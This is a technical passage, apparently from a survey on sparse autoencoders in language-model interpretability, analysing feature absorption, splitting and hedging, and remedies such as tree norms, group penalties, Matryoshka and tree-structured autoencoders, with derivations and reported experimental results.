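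The original absorption metric would not count this as absorption, because the parent latent still fires. The version by Karvonen and colleagues would give a score of 0.31. This score equals $\delta$, the fraction of the parent's direction that the child supplies, while the parent latent supplies the remaining $1-\delta$.

The tilt occurs because a small $\delta$ lowers the parent's coefficient by $\delta$ but raises the child's by only about $\delta^2/2$. If the penalty changes at all with small changes in the parent's coefficient, some tilt will lower it. A larger weight on the child's own term reduces the tilt but can't remove it. Tripling that weight lowers the best $\delta$ from 0.31 to 0.17.

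The L∞ norm avoids the tilt only while the parent is no stronger than the child. Suppose the input is $2f_1+f_2$. The parent's coefficient is now $2-\delta$, and the cost is

$$\max\big(2-\delta,\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\big)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

This falls from 3 at $\delta=0$ to 2.5 at $\delta=0.75$, where the two coefficients are equal, and then rises. For a parent of strength $m$ above 1 and a child of strength 1, the best $\delta$ is $(m^2-1)/(2m)$. If half the inputs have a parent of strength 1 and half have one of strength 2, the best single $\delta$ for both is about 0.35, slightly worse than the 0.31 that the L2 norm gives for equal strengths. Strengths vary in real activations, so the zero in the table is a special case.

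A flat penalty can also reduce absorption if it penalises general atoms less. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) use such a penalty, the adaptive lasso from statistics. They give each latent its own L1 weight, which falls as the latent's average activation rises, and add a squared L2 term to stabilise the codes. They aimed to avoid dead latents and the shrinkage of large activations, and tested the method on Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B.

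In Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, the parent occurred on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. If the weights are inversely proportional to average activation, the parent's weight is about a fifth of the child's. With weights of 0.2 and 1, and without the squared term, the penalty is 1.20 for the faithful dictionary and 1.41 for the absorbed one, and the best $\delta$ is 0.20. The dictionary tilts less than under the L2 tree norm, and the weighting doesn't require a tree. Chaudhry and colleagues measured reconstruction, sparsity and dead latents rather than absorption, so it is an open question whether the benefit appears in practice.

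### Several children under one parent

Suppose the parent has many children, of which at most one is present at a time, just as a token can't be both "short" and "sand". Each input contains either the parent alone or the parent with one child. The other children's coefficients are zero, so the penalties in the table apply to each child separately. Under a flat penalty, every child can absorb the parent, and each new child latent adds another exception to the parent latent.

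Full absorption is less favorable when a parent's children often occur together. If two fully absorbed children were present at once, their atoms would add the parent's direction twice, and a nonnegative parent coefficient could not subtract the excess.

If the parent always appears with one of its children, absorption becomes splitting. For example, the parent "starts with L" has two children, lower-case and capital. The fully absorbed dictionary has one atom for "starts with a lower-case l" and another for "starts with a capital L". The general latent never fires, so training can drop it or use it for something else. The L1 penalty per token falls from 2 to 1.41, and the dictionary needs two atoms instead of three. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, similarly says that the usual objective doesn't distinguish between activating a general latent and a specific one.

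The tree norm also discourages this kind of splitting. If the two split atoms occupy the child positions, the penalty is 2.83 per token. Keeping a general atom at the root reduces it to 2.41 with L2 norms and 2 with L∞, even without any tilt.

A hierarchical penalty would not help with splitting that involves no parent feature. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) consider features that occupy several dimensions, such as the months of the year, which form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B. Suppose a dictionary already has orthogonal atoms $v_1$ and $v_2$ that span a two-dimensional feature. When both are active with positive coefficients, soft thresholding leaves a remainder of $\lambda$ along each. The remainder has an inner product of $\lambda\sqrt2$ with the diagonal atom $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$. This exceeds the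 L1 threshold of $\lambda$, so adding the diagonal atom lowers the objective.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove the same for any new direction within the feature's space, provided that $\lambda$ is small enough and each code is optimised exactly. They note that the argument does not cover TopK, but show that a tight limit on active atoms causes splitting for a different reason. If only one atom may be active for a two-dimensional feature, each atom covers only a narrow range of directions, so halving the permitted error at least doubles the lower bound on the number of atoms. A tree norm would not correct this splitting, because the resulting atoms, such as those for January and February, are not parent and child.

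*From Flat to Hierarchical* includes a toy experiment close to the case of exclusive children. Its data come from a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, with one or two features active at a time and 1.36 on average. The plain, batch TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders were tuned to use 1.36 latents per input, which is what a faithful dictionary needs. This makes the test fairer than one that allows too few latents for the correct answer. It would be easy to add an autoencoder with a tree norm to the experiment.

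### The tree has to be right

The calculation so far places the parent's atom above the child's. But the tree norm sets penalties by position, and training decides which atom goes where. Jenatton and colleagues allow several separate trees in one dictionary, which seems necessary for a language model with many unrelated general concepts. If one of these trees has an unused root, the absorbed atom for "short" can move there, next to "starts with S" instead of below it.

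At the root, the combined atom belongs to only one group that matters for this input. Its penalty is 1.41 under either tree norm and 1 under the count, the same as under L1 and L0. The faithful arrangement has a penalty of at least 2. The penalties therefore favor absorption again, and the tree norm does not prevent it if there are spare root positions. If every atom is a root, the tree norm is the L1 norm.

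Competition for root positions could prevent this. Under the L∞ norm, moving the atom for "short" to a root lowers the penalty by about 0.59 each time the word occurs. If the move displaces a general feature to a child position, it raises the penalty by about 1 each time that feature appears without its parent. A rare word would therefore usually not displace a common concept. This depends on having few enough roots that features must compete for them, and nobody knows how many general concepts a language model represents.

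Even with one root, a child concept can take the top position if it is nearly as common as the general one. If 80% of L words are lower-case, the atom for lower-case L words can become the root, with the atom for capitals as its child. The average penalty is then $0.8\times1.41+0.2\times2.83$, or about 1.70. This is lower than the 2 for the faithful arrangement with L∞, and much lower than the 2.41 with L2.

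### From the cheapest dictionary to a trained one

These penalty values assume exact reconstruction, so they are a reliable guide only when $\lambda$ is small. The comparison also covers only dictionaries along a single path and assumes that every code is optimal, which a trained encoder does not guarantee.

Chaudhry and colleagues explain dead latents by the fact that ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative. A parent latent can have the same problem on a single kind of token. If its input on "short" is already negative, its encoder row gets no gradient from those tokens, even if turning the latent on would lower the total loss. Training with a tree norm from the beginning might avoid this state, but adding the norm to an autoencoder that has already absorbed the feature might not repair it.

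No plain autoencoder recovered the true dictionary in Plascencia's experiments, which is another reason for caution. In one setting, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 atoms raised the median similarity between features and their closest atoms only from 0.57 to 0.71. It also produced the only cases of splitting, in 5 of 20 runs. Repeating the experiment with a correct tree in the penalty would show whether the theoretical advantage remains after training.

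### Tests on language models

A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no experiment that applies a tree norm, or a group lasso over sets of latents, to language-model activations. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a tree into the autoencoder, but its stated loss has reconstruction and auxiliary terms and no tree norm.

The closest test comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who divided the latents into groups and selected which groups could be active. For GPT-2 Small, they used 4,096 groups of six latents. The encoder computes all six values in each group, keeps the 20 groups with the largest L2 norms unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. This fixed limit replaces the group lasso's gradual shrinkage, much as TopK replaces L1. A further penalty encourages each group to use no more dimensions than it needs.

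They compared this method with three ordinary types of autoencoder of the same total width, trained on the same 300 million tokens. On the first-letter task, where they scored individual latents, complete absorption was 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for the best alternative. Across ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and animals, absorption averaged 23.9%, compared with 46.4% for the best alternative. For these families, they scored each group as one unit, so any absorption within a group would not count.

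The improvement came with lower scores on two other measures. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance on a normalised scale, compared with about 99.6% for the alternatives. In an automated test of how well short descriptions predict when a unit fires, the score was 83.2%, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the alternatives. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group containing several related values may be harder to describe in one phrase.

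These results fit part of the calculation. If a parent and child share a group, silencing the parent doesn't free a place for another group, so the limit on active groups doesn't favor absorption. But if they are in different groups, absorption still reduces the number of active groups from two to one. The method doesn't make any latent the parent of another.

Reducing group size from six latents to two raised average absorption from 23.9% to 43.4% on the concept families, but only from 11.3% to 13.9% on the first-letter task. Large groups therefore seem to matter mainly for families with several related members. The smaller change on first letters is harder to explain by parents and children sharing a group, because each letter has far more than one word below it.

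Other recent work uses group penalties in autoencoders but groups different things. The penalty in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) links the codes of paired samples from two modalities, encouraging both samples to use the same latents. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. It clusters each image's patches into regions using the model's attention and the distance between patches.

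For each latent and each region, Liao and colleagues compute the L2 norm of the latent's activations on all the region's patches. The group penalty adds up these norms, encouraging patches in a region to share a small set of latents. A second penalty, exclusive sparsity, discourages a latent from being active in several regions. Each group therefore contains one latent's activations on several patches, whereas the group lasso in the table groups different latents for the same input.

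At layer 15, the overlap between a latent's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. This evidence is not fully independent, because the regions used for scoring come from the same clustering method as those used in training. A separate comparison of the penalties suggests that grouping did not cause the increase. The overlap was 0.524 with neither penalty, 0.522 with the group penalty alone, 0.568 with exclusive sparsity alone, and 0.555 with both. A test for absorption would need to check whether a latent for "dog" also fires on pugs, which an overlap score does not measure.

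## How do Matryoshka sparse autoencoders protect general features?

A tree norm requires a researcher to decide in advance which latents sit below which, but a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder only needs its latents to be in an order. Bussmann and colleagues named it after Russian nesting dolls because its dictionary contains a smaller dictionary, which may contain an even smaller one. During training, each dictionary has to reconstruct the input using only its own latents.

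### One code, several reconstructions

The encoder computes the code $f(x)$ once, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The decoder then makes several reconstructions, each from only the first $m$ latents:

$$\hat{x}_m=\sum_{j=1}^{m}f_j(x)\,d_j+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $d_j$ is the atom of latent $j$. The squared error of this reconstruction is the prefix loss for $m$. Training minimises the sum of the prefix losses over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of sizes, the largest of which is the whole dictionary:

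$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2+c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The last term is an auxiliary loss, taken from Gao and colleagues, that helps to keep latents from dying.

Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the purpose with a small language model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent fires on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent does not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which have their own latents. Suppose instead that a Matryoshka autoencoder has the latent for female words in a short prefix and the latent for "Lily" after it. The prefix has to reconstruct "Lily" without the later latent, so its reconstruction lacks the female direction if the general latent does not fire.

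Let $f_1$ be the direction for female words and $f_2$ the direction for "Lily". These are again orthogonal unit vectors, and the input is $f_1+f_2$. The short prefix contains only the parent latent, and the full dictionary contains both the parent and the child.

| Parent latent on $f_1+f_2$ | Squared error, short prefix | Squared error, full dictionary | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires at 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
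| silent (absorbed) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has only the full-dictionary loss, which is zero in both rows, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption. The prefix loss adds 1 to the total loss when the parent latent doesn't fire. The parent latent can't avoid this added loss by firing only for the short prefix, because its activation is the same in every reconstruction.

This protection has a limit, which one can calculate for an L1 penalty applied to each prefix. With the partly absorbed dictionaries from the earlier calculation, the loss on this input is

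$$1+\delta^2+\lambda\left(2(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right).$$

Without the prefix loss, the best $\delta$ is 1 for any positive $\lambda$. With it, the best $\delta$ at $\lambda=0.1$ is about 0.1, so the parent latent fires at 0.9 instead of 0. A little absorption remains because, as under the L2 tree norm, a very small $\delta$ lowers some terms of the objective by more than it raises others.

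For their larger experiments, Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty, keeping the $B\times K$ largest activations in each batch of $B$ inputs. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so an input's code no longer depends on the other inputs. Silencing the parent latent still allows another latent to be active in its place, but that latent now has to lower the total loss by more than silencing the parent raises it.

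### Where the prefixes end

The main experiments used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. If a parent is among the first 2,048 latents and its child is among the last 34,816, four prefixes contain the parent without the child, and each penalises absorption. If both are among the first 2,048, no prefix contains one without the other, so the loss does not protect the parent.

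Random prefixes avoid fixed boundaries of this kind. Bussmann and colleagues drew new prefix lengths for each batch from a distribution that favours short ones, and always included the full dictionary. A prefix boundary can then fall between any two latents, though this is unlikely for neighbours in a large dictionary. On dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, random prefixes performed about as well as fixed ones, with slightly lower scores on two tests.

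The idea of training on prefixes comes from *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022). That method trains an embedding, a vector that summarises an item such as an image, so that its first few entries are useful without the rest. Users can then shorten the vector to save memory or computing time. This saving was the purpose of the ordering, and individual entries didn't need to stand for concepts.

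Another acknowledged influence is nested dropout, which Rippel, Gelbart and Adams introduced in 2014 in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*. During training, nested dropout picks a random cut-off and removes every unit after that point, much like the random-prefix version of the Matryoshka autoencoder. For a linear autoencoder, nested dropout recovers the principal components in order of importance.

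### From a toy tree to a language model

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on data with a known hierarchy. They arranged 20 features in a tree and gave each a random direction in a 20-dimensional space. On average, 1.23 features were present at once. They trained a plain autoencoder and a Matryoshka autoencoder, each with 20 latents, and drew ten prefixes per batch for the Matryoshka one.

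The plain autoencoder showed absorption. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, parent latents stayed active alongside their children, and each atom closely matched one true feature, apart from small overlaps with others. This shows that the prefix losses can work as intended, at least when the dictionary is exactly the right size.

On the children's stories, a Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words alongside separate latents for "Lily", "Sue" and female names. These are selected examples, so the experiments on Gemma 2 2B are stronger evidence. Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka autoencoders on 500 million tokens of layer 12 activations, with the average number of active latents ranging from 20 to 320. They compared these autoencoders with six other types from SAEBench, using the same data in the same order. The table compares Matryoshka with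 plain BatchTopK at 40 active latents, with 65,536 latents in each dictionary.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| absorption rate, first-letter task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The drop in absorption is far too large to be a side effect of slightly worse reconstruction. Feature splitting also fell, since one latent per letter was usually enough.

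Other tests measured whether single latents isolate concepts. In one, a classifier learned to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender always went together. Removing the latents for gender should make the classifier rely on profession alone. Another test removed the latents for one class and checked whether only that class's classifier got worse. On both tests, Matryoshka autoencoders did considerably better than all six alternatives. They were also the best at sparse probing when few latents were active, and beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level.

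Bussmann and colleagues then trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the atoms of each dictionary to see how much the atoms had in common. For the largest dictionaries, this second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance among BatchTopK atoms but only 42% among Matryoshka atoms. Lower overlap would be expected if fewer child atoms contained their parents' directions, but it could also mean that fewer latents combined independent concepts such as "red" and "triangle".

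Matryoshka latents scored about as well as BatchTopK latents in an automated test of short descriptions. A latent with a few exceptions can still have a good short description, so the similar scores don't contradict the large difference in absorption.

Matryoshka autoencoders showed no such advantage on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers know which features of the board should be present. They did about as well as four other types, and slightly worse once 150 or more latents were active, which is a lot in a 512-dimensional space.

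### What the protection costs

Explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72% means about 7% more squared error. Bussmann and colleagues expected this kind of loss, because absorption is an efficient way to use a limited number of active latents. When many latents were active, putting the Matryoshka reconstructions back into Gemma gave next-token predictions about as good as those from the alternatives. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

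The balance between protection and reconstruction depends on the number of prefixes and the weights of their losses. In a shorter experiment, Bussmann and colleagues weighted each loss by the number of latents that its prefix adds, which gave the full dictionary more influence. The language model's predictions from the reconstructions became about as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption increased. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly compared with five, but made the predictions much worse and the latents less interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues chose five equally weighted prefixes.

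They also tried blocking the gradient between groups so that the losses of the larger prefixes would not change the earlier latents. This reduced absorption when few latents were active but worsened reconstruction and probing. A latent in a short prefix therefore seems to benefit from training together with the latents that refine it.

### Feature hedging

The method relies on a small dictionary learning clean general features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this often fails. When a dictionary is too small to have a separate latent for each of two correlated features, a single latent tends to mix them, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower error than reconstructing one perfectly.

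They demonstrated this with an autoencoder that had only one latent. The parent occurred on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. After training, the latent's overlap with the child was about a quarter of its overlap with the parent, in both the encoder and the atom.

One can calculate the same result. Let the latent's atom be $(\cos\theta)f_1+(\sin\theta)f_2$, and let the latent fire at the atom's inner product with the input. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs, where the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. Both features occur on 5%, where the error is $2-(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2$. The expected error is lowest when

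$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\times0.05}{0.25-0.05}=0.5,$$

so $\theta$ is about 13.3 degrees and the atom is proportional to $f_1+0.24f_2$. The expected error falls from 0.050 for the pure parent atom to 0.038. Inputs with only the parent get a little worse, but those with both features improve by more.

A larger sparsity penalty doesn't solve this. The child never occurs without the parent, so the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as a pure one. Its activation is about 1.20 when the child is present and 0.97 when the child is absent, which makes it a slightly biased measure of the parent.

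Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When Chanin and colleagues made two features merely more likely to occur together, the autoencoder's single latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature. An autoencoder with two latents learned both features correctly in each case, so having too few latents caused the hedging.

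The true features of Gemma 2 2B are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 additional latents, and trained both on another 250 million. If an old atom had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the old atom should lose that component. They calculated how much of the change in the old atoms lay along the new ones and subtracted the corresponding amount for random directions.

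In one case, the additional latent came to fire on stylesheet (CSS) files in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new atom fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets, among other things. This more general latent had apparently contained part of the stylesheet concept.

Hedging was much greater in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536. The trend is more convincing than the hedging that remained at the largest size, because random directions may be too weak a baseline. Learned atoms lie in the directions where activations vary most, and ordinary drift during training probably does too, so some of that drift could be counted as hedging. The trend is a problem for Matryoshka autoencoders because their short prefixes are narrow dictionaries, and the first prefix in the main Gemma experiment had 2,048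 latents.

### How far the parent tilts

The 13 degrees apply if the short prefix is trained alone. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the same atom is also used in the full reconstruction, where the child has its own latent and mixing only increases the error. We can calculate the effect by adding the two errors, ignoring any sparsity penalty.

On inputs with both features, the child latent can correct whatever the parent latent gets wrong. On inputs with only the parent, the full dictionary has an error of $\sin^2\theta$. If $\beta$ is the weight of the losses without the child relative to those with it, the best angle satisfies

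$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2q}{p-q}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1+\beta},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the rates of the parent and the child. For rates of 0.25 and 0.05, this gives the following angles.

| Prefix losses without the child | Prefix losses with the child | $\beta$ | Tilt of the parent's atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 13.3° |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 10.9° |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.0° |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.9° |

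With five equally weighted prefixes, the atom for a parent feature in the first group tilts almost 11 degrees towards a child in the last group, but only 3 degrees towards a child in the second. The child's atom turns away from the parent by the same angle, which may explain some of the small overlaps in the toy tree. In absorption, the child's atom turns towards the parent instead.

These angles are small enough that a hedged parent latent would still detect its concept well, whereas an absorbed one misses some cases entirely. But a real parent has many children, and its atom tilts slightly towards each. These errors add up, and they matter most when trying to add or remove the general concept without affecting the specific ones.

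Zhang and colleagues consider a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. They calculate that a Matryoshka autoencoder should use a separate latent for the part specific to a child whenever $\lambda$ is below that part's squared strength, however many children are present. The calculation assumes that the first atom points exactly along the parent's direction, which hedging tends to prevent.

### Weighting the prefixes

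Chanin and colleagues propose a "balance Matryoshka" autoencoder, which gives each prefix loss its own weight. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts it, so the right weight could make the two effects cancel.

One test used a parent feature with three equally common children and a short prefix of one latent. With a weight of zero on the short prefix, the parent latent showed absorption, and with a very large weight it showed hedging. A weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. Training started from the correct dictionary, so this shows that the right weight can preserve a good solution but not that training would find it.

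The cancellation happens in the encoder. Absorption doesn't change the parent's atom, so it can't undo the tilt that hedging causes in that atom. The low weight has to limit that tilt by itself.

Chanin and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They set the weight on each prefix's loss to a fixed multiple of the weight on the next larger prefix's loss. A multiple of 0 gives an ordinary autoencoder, and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka autoencoder. They trained ten autoencoders for each value, and a multiple of about 0.75 did better than either extreme on sparse probing, splitting and the test that removes one class at a time. At that value, the shortest prefix's loss has roughly a third of the weight of the full dictionary's loss.

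Absorption remained low at a multiple of 0.75. The test with professions and gender favoured higher multiples. Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain this, since that test should measure much the same thing as removing one class at a time. Their results still support a somewhat lower weight on short prefixes than Bussmann and colleagues chose. The two groups disagree mainly about how much absorption to accept in exchange for other improvements.

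No single weight suits every child. When Chanin and colleagues gave the three children rates of 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, the best weight still left slight absorption of the rarest and slight hedging of the most common. This is probably because, in the formulas above, the tilt from hedging grows with the child's rate $q$, while the best $\delta$ for absorption depends only on the penalty, since $\delta$ helps and hurts on the same inputs. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but leave this to future work.

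Absorption can also remain in a partial form. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call this soft absorption in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They look for it by checking whether the parent's activation rises or falls with that of its strongest child. Both hard and soft absorption reduced the quality of the hierarchies in the autoencoders they studied, which were trained on visual data and included some with a built-in hierarchy and some whose training encourages one. The small $\delta$ left in the L1 calculation is one way soft absorption could remain after Matryoshka training.

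### Do separate runs find the same features?

If early latents represent general concepts that are really in the model, training again from a different starting point should produce similar latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of consistency in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They paired the atoms of two dictionaries one to one to make the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, as high as possible. An average of 1 means that the dictionaries contain the same directions.

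They compared seven types of autoencoder on Pythia-160M, with about 16,000 latents and three runs per configuration. TopK and BatchTopK scored highest for consistency, with TopK reaching about 0.80. The seven included the Matryoshka version of BatchTopK, so the nested losses evidently did not produce the most consistent dictionary.

Early Matryoshka latents may be more stable than an average over the whole dictionary suggests, because they fire more often than later ones. In the TopK autoencoder, the average similarity between paired atoms was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. Comparing only the first prefixes of several independent runs would test whether early Matryoshka latents are also more consistent.

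Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find a stable core of latents. After training a Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, they estimated how much each early latent affected the model's next-token loss and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. They copied the encoder rows of these latents into a new autoencoder, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch. They repeated this process for seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two.

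Each round inherited its encoder rows from the previous one, so the repeated selection isn't evidence that independent runs agree. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling froze 197 random encoder rows instead. The new autoencoder almost stopped using the random rows, whereas the selected ones stayed in use. The selected directions are therefore useful to a newly trained autoencoder, even if a fresh run might not have found them. Reusing them reduced absorption compared with ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders, but the latents were much harder to describe when very few were active.

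### An order without parents

Prefix losses order latents by how much they reduce the error, which does not always match how general they are. Suppose the parent has a strength of 1 on 25% of inputs and the child occurs on 5%, as before, but with a greater strength. Once the child is more than $\sqrt5$ (about 2.2) times as strong as the parent, the best single atom points closer to the child but also contains some of the parent's direction. If the parent gets its own latent only in a later prefix, the short prefix encourages absorption instead of preventing it.

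Even the right order doesn't identify any latent's parent. As *Tree SAE* points out, Matryoshka autoencoders cannot show which features are related. A latent in the third group might refine any of the 6,144 latents before it, several of them, or none. Nothing requires an earlier latent to be active when a later one is, so the tree rule does not apply. With fixed prefixes, the order within a group has no meaning, because every prefix includes the whole group or none of it.

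A researcher can look for a latent's parents after training by comparing when latents fire. Bussmann and colleagues did this for their separate autoencoders of different sizes, linking a latent in a larger dictionary to one in a smaller dictionary if their activations were similar enough on the tokens where the more specific latent fired. Some latents matched several parents, and the published diagrams show only the closest one. The comparison depends on the parent still firing when its child does, so absorption can hide the link between them.

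## What happens when a tree is built into the autoencoder?

Matryoshka latents have an order but no parents. Four designs from 2025 and 2026 build more of the hierarchy into the network, and in three of them most or all of the specific latents have an explicit parent. The designs differ in how strictly a child depends on its parent and in whether the tree is chosen by the researcher or learned during training.

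### A small autoencoder under each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small autoencoder to every latent of an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The TopK autoencoder keeps 32 general latents per input. For each of these, the attached autoencoder projects the input into a space of four or eight dimensions, picks the strongest of its 16 or 64 sublatents, and adds the result to the reconstruction. The network only runs the attached autoencoders of active latents, so a sublatent can't fire without its parent.

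The design follows work by Park and others on how language models represent categories. They found that the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a correction specific to corgis, and that the corrections for all breeds lie in a low-dimensional space. The researcher fixes the tree's shape before training, with two levels and the same number of children under every parent. Training determines what each position represents, as it does in the trees of Jenatton and colleagues.

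The loss is the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the reconstruction from the general latents alone. Without this second term, a general latent could serve only as a switch for its sublatents. The term works like a Matryoshka prefix loss, but its low weight should limit hedging. If the parent is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the formula from the previous section gives a tilt of about 1.3 degrees for the parent's atom, compared with 7.0 degrees for equal weights.

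Muchane and colleagues trained the network on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the activations much better than a TopK autoencoder with the same number of general latents. A version with 64 sublatents per parent matched an ordinary autoencoder that needed four times the compute. Part of the gain probably comes from using more coefficients, since 32 general latents with one sublatent each make 64 active latents instead of 32.

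On the first-letter task, the autoencoder with a built-in tree showed less absorption than the TopK autoencoder, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. Its general latents also depended less on language. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two lists, versus 9.8 for the TopK autoencoder.

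The learned families look sensible, but they are often topics with subtopics rather than concepts with special cases. A latent for marriage has sublatents for engagement and divorce, and one for airports has a sublatent for airport size. The design selects exactly one sublatent for each active parent, even if none fits or several do. When Muchane and colleagues applied this design to the vectors for Gemma's vocabulary, the selected sublatent was usually weak unless it was relevant.

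### A forest of separate dictionaries

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) learn the tree during training. They train four autoencoders side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and each one reconstructs the whole input by itself. Every 5,000 steps, they match each latent in the three larger autoencoders to the latent in the next smaller one with the most similar encoder row, which becomes its parent. The 20% with the weakest matches get no parent.

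An additional loss ties each parent $i$ to its set of children $C_i$:

$$\Big\|f_i(x)\,d_i-\sum_{j\in C_i}f_j(x)\,d_j\Big\|_2^2 .$$

A loss term penalizes the difference between a parent's contribution and the sum of its children's contributions. Luo and colleagues give this term a weight of only 0.01, because larger weights worsened reconstruction. They also replace a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions at a rate of 5% when computing the reconstruction error.

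A child in this forest is a more detailed version of its parent, whereas a sublatent in the design of Muchane and colleagues adds a correction. So if "short" is a child of "starts with S", the atom for "short" should contain the S direction. With the vectors $s$ and $h$ from the earlier example, the extra loss on "short", before it is multiplied by its small weight, is $\|s-(s+h)\|^2=1$ if the parent fires and $\|s+h\|^2=2$ if it doesn't.

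This is only a preference, so a child can still fire without its parent. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the parent was active on 77% of a child's activations, compared with 66% when Luo and colleagues linked separately trained autoencoders by the same measure of similarity. On Qwen3 4B, another language model, the figures were only 35% and 31%. At 35%, the parent is inactive on about two thirds of its child's activations, so it hardly counts as a parent in the sense used so far. Luo and colleagues leave open whether such mismatches come from the method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

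Absorption fell in the larger dictionaries, although Luo and colleagues had not designed the forest to reduce it. They report one minus the benchmark score, which the table converts back so that lower is better.

| Latents | Forest | Separately trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 4,096 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 8,192 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| 16,384 | 0.078 | 0.156 |

At the largest size, absorption halved while the variance explained stayed almost the same, at 71.0% compared with 71.2%. The extra loss may explain the drop in absorption. Suppose the largest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S", whose parent is the S latent one level up, and a latent for "short", which has a different parent. If the S latent in the largest dictionary doesn't fire on "short", nothing in that dictionary matches what its parent contributes, and the extra loss rises.

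The smallest dictionaries had little absorption even when trained separately, so someone who only wants a reliable latent for a first letter could use one of those. The forest adds links from that latent to the more specific latents in the larger dictionaries.

### A gate between parent and child

*Tree SAE* (May 2026) makes the dependence absolute within a single dictionary. It arranges the latents in two or four layers and assigns each one a parent in some earlier layer, or an imaginary root that is always on. Let $f_c$ be the activation that the encoder computes for a child, and $f_p^*$ the final activation of its parent. The child's final activation is

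$$f_c^*(x)=\begin{cases}f_c(x)&\text{if } f_p^*(x)>0,\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The parent's activation has already passed through the parent's own gate, so a latent can fire only if all its ancestors do. The gate makes this tree rule a hard constraint and, unlike the tree norm, enforces it even when codes are nonnegative.

The gate removes the usual advantage of absorption, because turning off the parent on "short" would also turn off the child. But the gate depends only on whether the parent's activation is above zero. A parent that fires at 0.001 opens it completely, and a child with the atom $s+h$ can then supply almost the whole reconstruction. That code has two active latents, as does the faithful one. Like the tree count in the earlier calculation, the gate therefore makes the faithful and absorbed dictionaries equally good.

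The training loss has to break the tie. *Tree SAE* adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, where each reconstruction uses all the latents up to that layer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|x-\hat{x}_{\le l}\|_2^2 .$$

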